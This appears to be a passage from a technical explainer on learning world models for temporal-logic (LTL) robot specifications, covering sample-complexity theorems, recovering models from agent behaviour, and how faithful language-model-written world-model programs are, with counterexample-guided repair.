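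The model can also underestimate the probability of satisfying a goal. If a door to the lab opens with probability 0.0001 per step but the model treats it as permanently shut, a robot that waits for the door satisfies `F lab` with probability 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

The same arithmetic applies to a program that passes its tests. If a program correctly predicts $N$ independently drawn transitions, its error rate on transitions from the same distribution is below about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 correct predictions, the bound is 0.3% per step. For a 1,000-step task, this makes $He$ equal to 3, which is too large to be useful. Reducing $He$ to 0.01 would take about 300,000 correct predictions. The bound also holds only if the new policy visits states and actions in the same proportions as the test data, and planning for a goal often changes those proportions.

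### Which specifications an agent can learn

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $d$ the user chooses, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-d$. The number of samples it needs can depend on $\varepsilon$, $d$, the numbers of states and actions, and the specification, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

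Yang, Littman and Carbin worked out in 2021 which LTL formulas allow this. They proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a PAC algorithm with a polynomial number of samples exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always decides it. None of the four clauses in the robot's specification is finitary. (Alur and colleagues proved independently that some safety specification is not learnable. The 2021 theorem covers every formula outside the finitary class.)

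The theorem holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state any number of times, without first having to reach that state. It also holds however the algorithm uses the samples, so it covers an algorithm that has a language model write a program to fit them and then plans with that program.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments that an agent can't easily tell apart. In both, a robot stands in a hall with a red button and a green button. Each press works with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. In environment 1, when a press works, the red button lets the robot into the lab and the green button drops it into a pit for good. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. The specification is `F lab`. In either environment, a robot that keeps pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1.

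No policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both environments if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. Under any policy, the robot eventually leaves the hall with probability 1, and the button it has just pressed leads to the lab in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so at least one is at most 1/2.

Presses that do nothing look the same in both environments, so if the $N$ samples contain no exit from the hall, the algorithm cannot tell which environment it is in. Its policy is then near-optimal with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of them.

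The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, so in that environment the algorithm fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. For this to be no more than $d$,

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\log(2d)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $d = 0.05$, this gives about 2,302 samples for $p = 0.001$ and about 2.3 million for $p = 0.000001$. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, and $p$ could always be smaller, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

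The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a loop that the robot can repeat any number of times while whether the formula holds still depends on what the robot does afterwards. For `G not hot`, the loop is staying at the dock, after which the robot can still enter the hot cell. For `F lab`, the loop is waiting outside the lab, after which the robot can still go in. In the pair of environments, the hall has the labels of the loop, one exit continues the loop forever, and the other leads to the event that changes the result. Finding the right exit is just as hard as it was for `F lab`.

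Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested 15 existing algorithms, made by combining five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three learning rules such as Q-learning. They ran them in the two-button environment, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and on a small grid with sticky cells and traps. For each setting they measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples this share rose from 0 to 1, but the number of samples needed to reach 0.9 rose steeply as $p$ fell. They describe this growth as exponential, although the lower bound grows only in proportion to $1/p$. An engineer with a real robot wouldn't know $p$, and so couldn't use these results to tell how many samples the robot needed.

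### What the user has to know in advance

The theorem applies to algorithms that must work in every environment. Most ways around it either change the specification or assume a known number that describes the environment.

A goal with a fixed horizon, such as "Stay out of the hot cell for the first 1,000 steps", is finitary, so the guarantee is available. The agent can learn on the product of the environment and a finite automaton, with a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. Learning can still take a very large number of samples. The paper's upper bound grows with the fourth power of the horizon and the square of the number of product states, and the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

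Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that an objective is learnable from finitely many samples if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps get scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Discounting gives reward machines this property. If no reward is larger than $r$, everything after step $H$ is worth at most $r\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. For the robot's reward machine, with a largest reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this falls below 0.01 after 88 steps. `G not hot` has no such horizon, since two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

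Several methods replace an LTL formula with a discounted objective whose optimal policy becomes optimal for the formula as the discount factors approach a limit. Yang and colleagues prove that such an objective is learnable for any fixed discount factors, but how close to the limit the factors must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities. An agent can therefore be guaranteed to learn a good policy for the objective without knowing whether that policy is good for the formula.

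Suppose the user knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.0001. After about 30,000 tries of a command without a slip, the user can rule out that slip with 95% confidence. Ruling out one suspected slip for each of the robot's 396 combinations of cell and command, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 90,000 tries per combination, or 36 million moves in total.

Such a number is easy to get for a board game. If the rules call for two dice, each ordered pair of faces has probability 1/36. Unlike the algorithms in the theorem, a language model given the rules has this information before it receives any data. No written source gives comparable probabilities for wheels on a floor.

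Even if the agent knows which transitions are possible, the number of samples it needs can be unbounded. In a modified two-button hall, pressing the red button in environment 1 leads to the lab with probability $0.9p$ and to the pit with probability $0.1p$, and pressing the green button reverses these probabilities. As before, environment 2 swaps the buttons. Both environments have the same possible transitions, but the agent still needs to see an exit, so the required number of samples grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

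*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the time it takes for a run's long-term behavior to become apparent. In a finite model, under a fixed policy that depends only on the current product state, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The *ε-recurrence time* $T$ is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest value over all such policies.

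Given $T$, the problem has a finite horizon again. If the agent knows every transition probability to within $\varepsilon/(|S|T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, the errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps. The algorithm treats an action in a state as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. In the learned model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state where the specification is already satisfied, so the agent has a reason to try it. The optimism condition in WorldCoder has a similar effect. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy in the model, follows it for $T$ steps and updates the counts. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unknown action within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-d$, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best.

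Perez and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 0.1$, their formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program ran for about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. They suspect that far fewer tries would be enough, and a second experiment on a chain of eight states supports this.

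$T$ is hard to know. A formula bounds it using only the smallest transition probability and the number of states, but the bound is exponential in the number of states. For the 12-state grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps.

A user with none of these numbers can still get a weaker guarantee. One algorithm from 2019 runs for as long as the user allows and returns a policy and an estimate of $\varepsilon$. In a bad case, the estimate is 1, a bound that every policy satisfies.

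### Reaching a place and returning to it forever

`F lab` and `G F dock` are both unlearnable without extra knowledge, but they need different knowledge. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) shows this for an agent that can sample any action in any state.

When the goal is to reach a set of states that the agent then never leaves, knowing a bound $B$ on the settling time is enough for a guarantee from finite data. $B$ is the longest average time, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that use only the current state, before the run enters the states it will keep revisiting. In the two-button hall, $B$ is about $1/p$, so knowing $B$ already means knowing how long the wait for an exit may be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair are enough, and no algorithm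 can do substantially better.

$B$ is not sufficient when the goal is to visit a place infinitely often. Suppose the robot can take one of two corridors. The left one leads to a dock with probability 1/2 and to a dead end otherwise. The right one leads to a closed room with a second dock behind a door, which opens with probability $\beta$ at each try. From that dock the robot can return to the room and try again. If $\beta = 0$, the robot can never reach the second dock, so it should go left. If $\beta$ is positive, however small, it should go right, because it will then dock infinitely often with probability 1. In both cases the robot settles almost at once, since after going right it never leaves the room and the area behind the door. $B$ therefore stays small and gives no information about $\beta$.

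The agent therefore also needs a lower bound $p$ on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside end components, the regions where an agent can stay forever. Wagner and colleagues prove that about $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state and action are enough, and that this is nearly the best possible. Their algorithm finds the largest end components from the observed transitions, merges each into a single state, and solves the remaining reachability problem. The result also covers tasks with a constraint, such as maximizing the probability of servicing the lab forever while returning to the dock forever with probability at least 0.9.

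The two terms are added, so requiring "forever" may increase the total only slightly. With $B = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the term $B/\varepsilon^2$ is 200,000, and $1/p$ is larger only if $p$ is below 0.000005.

| Specification | What the user must know | Samples, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| `F lab`, where the robot stays once it arrives | $B$ | $B/\varepsilon^2$ per state and action |
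| `G F dock` | $B$ and $p$ | $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$ per state and action |
| any LTL formula, on the product | $T$ | $\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert\,T^3/\varepsilon^4$ in total |

The last row, from Perez and colleagues, is not directly comparable with the others, because their agent has to start every run from the initial state.

### Learning with no such knowledge

An agent that knows none of these numbers can guess them and make the guesses more cautious over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least $2^{-k}$. It then collects enough runs to find, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$, a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best one.

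The guess may be too high in early stages, but it eventually drops below the true smallest probability, and the guarantee is valid from then on. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once $2^{-k}$ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm produces only optimal policies. Learning through average rewards, by comparison, guarantees only that the satisfaction probability approaches the best value.

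This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because the agent can't tell when it has reached the stage from which its policies are optimal. That stage depends on the smallest probability and on the gap, and the agent doesn't know either. In the worst case, the guarantee also comes too late to be practical. For 100 cells, four actions and probabilities in tenths, the paper's lower bound on the gap is so small that it guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 3,658.

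In practice the policies were good much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability did not begin to converge until around stage 16. The agent had an optimal policy long before it had evidence that the policy was good. This is encouraging for a user who only wants the robot to work, but it doesn't help someone who has to certify the robot's safety.

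Wagner and colleagues have a similar scheme for recurrence, in which the assumed settling time grows and the tolerance shrinks as the number of samples increases. It also converges with probability 1, but the time of convergence is unknown.

### What success at long goals implies about the model

So far the question has been whether data can produce a good enough model or policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start with an agent that already does well at long sequences of goals. They prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

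Their goals are LTL formulas made of subgoals that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The agent meets the subgoals in order, and a goal may offer a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. An agent has failure rate $f$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-f$ times the best possible. For $n > 1$, anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

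$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's command slips with an unknown probability. The robot has to give the command 100 times, returning to the same cell between attempts. It can succeed either by slipping at most $r$ times or by slipping more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent robot picks the more likely one. If the true slip probability is 0.1, its choice switches when $r$ is near 10, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. More repetitions make the estimate more precise.

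For a slip probability of 0.1, an agent with $f = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ must have a model accurate to within about 0.045. Relative to the probability, the bound is much weaker for rare events, such as the slips that decide whether `G not hot` holds. If the probability is 0.0001, the allowed error is about 0.0015, or 15 times the probability, so the agent may treat the slip as impossible. Reducing the allowed error to 0.0001 would require competence at goals with more than 22,000 subgoals.

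The result requires goals deeper than a single step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step and still contain no information about the transition probabilities.

The experiments tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on agents trained with random walks of different lengths. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

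The theorem requires an agent that doesn't randomise and a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and every state reachable from every other. The last condition excludes pits, one-way doors and a hot cell that permanently disables the robot, so the theorem doesn't apply to environments with irreversible failures. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their method to agents that follow LTL instructions, such as DeepLTL, to find out why they go wrong.

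### Checking an agent's model one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal at which the agent fails more often than that. Failures compound. If a robot is 90% as likely as the best policy to complete an errand, and the goal is to run that errand 50 times in a row, its chance of success is only about 0.5% of the best possible.

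Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. The agent tries the transition $n$ times and has to commit to getting it exactly $r$ times or exactly $r+1$ times. The binomial formula gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\Pr(r+1)}{\Pr(r)} = \frac{n-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when $P > (r+1)/(n+1)$. As $r$ goes up, an optimal agent's choice switches once, and the switch places $P$ in an interval of width $1/(n+1)$. Taking the midpoint gives an error of at most half that width. For an agent with failure rate $f$ below 1/2 on these particular goals, the bound becomes

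$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2f)} + \frac{f}{1-2f}\,P(1-P).$$

In experiments with a 20-state environment, this came to 0.67% at $n = 100$, compared with 5.31% for the 2025 bound. But those experiments covered only probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. For a slip with probability 0.0001, with $n = 100$ and $f = 0.01$, the 2025 formula gives 0.0014 and the new one gives 0.0051, so the older bound is tighter for rare events. Neither bound is tight enough to distinguish such a slip from an impossible one.

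The test also needs the true value of $P$, or a very good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. It certifies a transition only if the true value is consistent with the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues show that behaviour alone is not enough, because if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. The method therefore suits an audit, where the tester already knows the environment and wants to find out which parts the agent knows.

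One experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door placed at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent planned with a model estimated from limited experience. It reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when the task was to write on the paper.

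## How faithful program-written world models are

The bounds in the previous section assume that a world model is slightly wrong everywhere. A program written by a language model tends instead to reproduce most transitions exactly and get a few rules completely wrong. How much these errors matter depends on which rules are wrong and what the user does with the world model.

### How a wrong transition changes a verdict

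Suppose the real floor has a patch of oil at (3, 1), and a robot that drives into that cell slides into the hot cell below it.

```python
def T_real(s, a):                        # the real floor, with oil at (3, 1)
    t = T(s, a)
    return (3, 0) if t == (3, 1) else t
```

The model `T` leaves out the slide. It mispredicts 4 of the 400 combinations of cell and command, so it is 99% accurate. In the model, the 22-command tour satisfies the whole specification. On the real floor, the robot slides into the heat at step 18, on its way home through row 1. A 24-command tour that returns through row 2 would have been safe, but the model gives the planner no reason to prefer it.

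Now suppose the floor has no oil, but the language model got the edges wrong, so that a robot leaving on one side comes back on the other:

```python
def T_wrap(s, a):                        # a faulty model: the edges are joined
    return (s[0] + MOVES[a][0]) % 10, (s[1] + MOVES[a][1]) % 10
```

In `T_wrap`, the shortest route from the dock to the lab is four "west" commands. A real robot following them pushes against the edge four times and stays at the dock. The same mistake causes a false alarm about the tour, which ends by repeating "west" forever. Those commands keep the real robot docked, but in `T_wrap` they take the simulated robot round to column 9 and into the hot cell at step 29.

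The direction of the error matters because a model with missing transitions has too few runs and a model with invented ones has too many:

| Error in the model | "Every run satisfies the formula" | "Some run satisfies the formula" |
|---|---|---|
| A missing transition | may be wrongly confirmed | may be wrongly denied |
| An invented transition | may be wrongly denied (a false alarm) | may be wrongly confirmed (a false route) |

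So a model that contains every real run is enough to prove that something never happens, even if it also contains imaginary runs. A model that contains only real runs is enough to find a plan that works, even if some real runs are missing. In a deterministic model, a wrong prediction omits the true transition and adds a false one, so all four mistakes are possible.

A world model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether checking a plan with it will give the right verdict. A model that mispredicts every move in rows 6 to 9 is only 60% accurate, but checking the tour with it still gives the right verdict because the tour never goes above row 4.

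A model can also lack a variable. In the requirement `G (low -> F dock)`, "low" means that the battery is low. But the state is (6, 0) whether the robot is at the lab with a full battery or an almost empty one, so no labelling function can compute "low" from it. Some missing variables can be detected from the recordings. If the model has no variable for a locked door, the same state and action will have two different recorded results, and no deterministic program can reproduce both. A missing battery variable causes no such contradiction until the battery runs out.

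Labels don't appear in a record of states, actions and next states, so a program can reproduce all the transitions and still have a wrong labelling function. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* demonstrates a similar problem with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board. A program written without the hiding rule predicted every sampled transition correctly but returned the right view of the board for only 2% of the sampled positions.

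### Programs that run but have the wrong structure

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 410 world models from English descriptions. The world models cover several players, chance events and hidden information. Nine of the descriptions were of simple games, for which the researchers wrote their own reference models. Each language model wrote three world models of each of these games, giving 135 candidates.

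Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checks whether the program runs, whether its probabilities add up to 1, and whether its states and actions are consistent with each other. Only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean structural agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To compute the agreement, a program first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, since their names may differ. It then follows both models for three steps from the start and compares where each action leads, with what probability, and where the game ends. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the candidate reproduces. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's structure that the reference supports. The score combines them as

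$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{coverage} \cdot \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}.$$

A candidate with all ten of the reference's transitions and thirty invented ones has coverage 1, precision 0.25 and a score of 0.4.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean score | Exact matches | Mean score, looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 | 0.79 |
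| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 | 0.52 |

In the games, the language models mostly added structure. For a bidding game with two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 wrote a world model with four levels and 101 states, although the task ruled out invented bids. A planner may find a winning strategy in such a model that the real game doesn't allow. In open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left things out. Measured against lists of expected features, their precision was 0.77 to 0.86, but their coverage was only 0.21 to 0.38. Omissions are more worrying for safety requirements, because a world model that lacks a dangerous event has no run that contains it.

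The 0.366 score probably makes the models look worse than they are for planning. The last column of the table, taken from an appendix, scores the same candidates with a looser matching method. That method more than doubles most of the scores and puts a different language model first. The stricter method also penalises harmless differences in detail. When Djaffal and colleagues tried their scoring on ten small handwritten models, one model scored 0.68 mainly because it split events more finely than its reference.

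The same could happen on the robot's floor. A model that stores the robot's last command alongside its cell has several states for most cells, and a structural comparison with the reference model may count the extra states as errors. But any list of commands produces the same trace in both models, and verdicts depend only on the trace, so the models agree on every LTL formula over the robot's four propositions.

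In other respects the score is too lenient. Within three steps of the dock, the robot can reach only ten cells, which include neither the sample store nor the lab. The comparison would miss the oil at (3, 1), which the robot can't reach before its fourth move. Djaffal and colleagues also turned off the language models' reasoning in the game track and counted only first attempts, and they did not test how well a planner does with the world models. So the study shows convincingly that passing an audit is weak evidence of a correct model, but it can't show how often the errors would change a verdict.

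The researchers sent each request three times with the randomness setting at zero, and only 4 of the 45 pairs of language model and game matched the reference every time. A user who checks a specification on a newly written world model may therefore get a different answer if the model is generated again.

### Planning through a program that is right

The favourable evidence comes from small worlds whose rules the language model receives in writing. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated software project in which an agent chooses between actions such as shipping features and fixing bugs. The final score is the number of features shipped minus the number of bugs and half the accumulated technical debt. At each of 12 steps, a planner tries every sequence of three actions in its model, then takes the first action of the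 best sequence in the real simulation.

| What the planner used | Final score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| the program written by a language model | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| the true simulation | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| a language model predicting each next state | 0.0 | 86 seconds |
| no model, a fixed rule of thumb | 5.0 | – |
| no model, random actions | 3.8 | – |

The first two scores are equal because the program copied the simulation's rules exactly. Any temporal formula would get the same verdict in the program as in the simulation.

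The zero is less informative. The language model was so slow that the planner looked only two steps ahead with it. When a reply was not a readable state, the software also assumed that nothing had changed, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how often this happened. The language model was a small one with 7 billion parameters, too, so the result says little about what a leading model would do. (Several of the authors work at Quome, the company behind the software that the paper presents.)

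The result also depends heavily on the written rules. When the language model saw only recorded transitions, its program was right on 43% of test cases chosen to cover every branch of the rules. A 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but scored 33% on the test cases. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the recordings. Debt causes bugs in this world, but an agent that acts at random rarely builds up enough debt for the effect to show, so the data fit several rules equally well.

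In a further experiment, the agent had to identify the true rule among 108 candidates. Picking whichever action would best split the remaining candidates took 11.2 transitions on average, compared with 14.7 for random actions, which also left two of the five hidden rules unresolved.

The programs also became less accurate as the number of interacting rules grew. With 4 rules, all given in writing, they were right on every test case. With 8 rules they were right on 53%, with 12 on 25%, and with 16 on 15%. These figures are again for the 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger model would presumably handle more rules, but Schwoebel and colleagues didn't test how many.

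"Verified" in the paper's title means that a program has the right form, runs, and satisfies a list of conditions on a set of test states. With an even smaller language model, every program passed these tests, but none was correct on every branch.

A user who doesn't have the true rules can have the language model write the program several times and look for disagreements between the versions. Across 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error with no false alarms. This works only if the programs make different mistakes. If the model misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way each time, the majority will be wrong.

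### A model that passes its tests and still loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* examines a small chess-like game. If play reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces left wins. This tie-break decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A model without the rule correctly predicts over 98% of the positions that a planner visits. Against an opponent with the true rules, a planner using such a model scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, while a planner with the true rules scored 49.5%.

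The researcher wrote that faulty model by hand to isolate the effect of one rule. Programs that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from incomplete rules did worse. Nine of the 20 programs passed the test on random games, and planners using those nine won 34.5% of their games. The nine passed only because the tie-break had not decided any game in their test sample. The calculation used for the exits in the two-button hall gives a 36% chance that the tie-break decides none of 40 random games. Reducing that chance below 1% takes about 180 games, or about 18,000 for a rule a hundred times rarer.

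The problem did not appear in small games. For tic-tac-toe, the study compared a world model written as a program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no errors that could affect a planner. The danger comes from rules that an agent often triggers when pursuing a goal but rarely when acting at random. A robot with a temporal specification is likely to trigger such rules, because the specification can require sequences, such as completing a delivery and then heading home, that a robot driving at random seldom carries out.

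The most effective remedy was to change where the tests come from. In a game built to show the problem, a faulty program passed all 8,156 tests drawn from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing just one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. For the robot, the equivalent is to compare the model with the real floor along the tour, preferably using a cheap substitute robot. This would reveal the oil at (3, 1).

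### Video games and ARC-AGI-3

In Atari games, exact programs are still out of reach. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, had a language model write simulators from recorded play and a short file describing each game. They held each action for 8 or 16 frames and tested whether the simulator put the player's character at exactly the right pixel position. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was so for 48.7% of the actions that the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. The agent still reached five of eight subgoals, since a planner that looks again after every action can recover from a bad prediction. A proof about a whole run gets no such corrections. (PoE-World's own planner was too slow for the comparison, so the 0.3% measures its predictions under a different planner.)

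ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. The first version kept its theory of the game as text. The second also had to maintain it as a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to make the program reproduce everything observed so far. All four could write and run throwaway code. The score combines levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

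The version that tested its program against the record scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort, beating the version that only simplified by 0.6 to 8.6 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the text version. Requiring a program without testing it this way lowered the score in three of the four settings. The language model and effort level often affected the score more than the version did. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level in 10,111 actions and the version with the tested program did so in 7,758, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

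So a strong agent can play these games well without a program that models them. However, each agent played each game only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the games in training, since it was released after they were public. The result is also somewhat less relevant to temporal specifications, because a model checker can't run on notes. Checking a specification before the agent acts requires an explicit model, even if the agent can play without one.

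### The direct test

None of these studies checks the same temporal formulas on a program-written model and in the real environment and counts how often the verdicts agree, which is what a user with a specification most wants to know. No other published study appears to have done this either. The test would be fairly easy to run for games, where the true rules already exist as code. It should count unsafe plans that the model accepts separately from safe plans that it rejects, because the two errors have very different consequences.

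The nearest experiment uses a neural world model and a logic of legal obligations. In Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, a simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a 3 by 3 grid whose centre is off limits. The planner discards every action that the world model predicts would break the rules. In the simulator, the whole cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, about six times as often as without the rules. In the other runs, the cube entered a forbidden cell despite the filtering. Adding a safety margin around the predicted position raised the share of runs without a violation to 88.7%.

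### Repairing the model with counterexamples

When a model checker finds a violation, it returns the run that contains it, and the agent can try that run in the real environment:

```python
def try_out(commands, s):                # s is the robot's real position
    for a in commands:
        t = drive(s, a)                  # where the real robot ends up
        if t != T(s, a): return "correct the model", (s, a, t)
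        s = t
    return "correct the plan", None
```

In the false alarm from the model with joined edges, the counterexample is the tour followed by seven more "west" commands. The real robot matches the model for 22 steps. At step 23 the model predicts column 9 but the robot stays at the dock, so the function returns that transition. A language model can then rewrite the program to fit the transition, and the checker runs again. If every prediction had matched, the robot would be in the hot cell and the plan would be at fault. It is safer to try such a run in a simulator or to leave out the last command, although leaving it out means the last prediction isn't tested.

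This loop is older than language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) credits it to a 1999 paper by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, who called it black-box checking. They combined model checking with two other techniques: automata learning, which builds a state machine from a system's inputs and outputs, and conformance testing, which looks for differences between a system and a model of it. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes the procedure for a deterministic system and a safety formula:

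1. Learn a model from the system's responses.
2. Check the formula on the model.
3. If there is a counterexample, run it on the system. If the system also violates the formula, report the violation. Otherwise use the run to improve the model, and return to step 2.
4. If there is no counterexample, test whether the system and the model behave alike. If they differ, improve the model and return to step 2. Otherwise report that no violation was found.

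Only the last step can reveal the oil, because the model without oil has no counterexample for the tour and so gives step 3 nothing to try. Conformance tests can only sample the system's behaviour, so finding no violation is weaker than a proof. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) adds that repeating the cycle generally takes a lot of resources.

Counterexamples to liveness properties need more care because they never end. Suppose the checker returns a loop of commands on which the robot supposedly never docks again. If the real system is deterministic and has at most $n$ states, the agent can test this by repeating the loop $n$ times. By then, some repetition must have ended in a state where it or an earlier one began, so if the robot hasn't docked yet, it never will, however long the loop continues. On the robot's floor $n$ is 100, but for most real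 systems nobody knows $n$.

False routes are repaired in the same way, as when WorldCoder encountered the locked door. But in the chess-like game, GPT-5.4 models never worked out the missing tie-break from examples, even ones chosen to show it. Supplying the rule in words worked much better. A counterexample reliably shows that the world model is wrong, but the language model may fix only that case and miss the general rule.

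*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies the loop to software. Its system replaces parts of a program with simplified stand-ins. These can behave in ways the real parts can't, so the system replays suspected bugs on the actual code before reporting them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write world models in PRISM, an input language for probabilistic model checkers, and revise them whenever the checker returns a counterexample. This would avoid having to translate Python into logic, but the paper reports no experiments.

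### Checking and training models with known facts

Users can detect some errors without any recordings by checking the model against what they already know about the world. For example, one command never moves the robot more than one cell on its floor. If the proposition "jumped" marks transitions that break this rule, `G not jumped` must hold on every run of a correct model. The model with joined edges violates this formula on the first "west" from the dock, so the model must be wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues use the same idea when they reject programs that break stated conditions. This check does not detect that the oil is missing, because a model without oil obeys every rule that the user thought to write down.

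Andreoni and colleagues use such formulas to train the neural network that recognises objects in their agent's images. The training data records whether certain formulas, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", held in each run, but doesn't label individual objects. Training adjusts how the network classifies the images until its output fits both the known rules and these records. With as few as 50 runs, the network recognised the objects almost perfectly.

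The network can also satisfy a rule in a useless way. Under one formula, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network could satisfy this by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by letting the formula adjust only the network's predictions about walls. Without that restriction, the network recognised objects poorly.

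Explicit rules were especially useful when the world changed. In one test, a door that used to stay open began to open and close on alternate steps. The researchers replaced the transition rules without changing the trained network, and the agent solved 94.9% of the tasks. A neural world model trained on the old door, with no way to receive the new rule, solved 7.2%.

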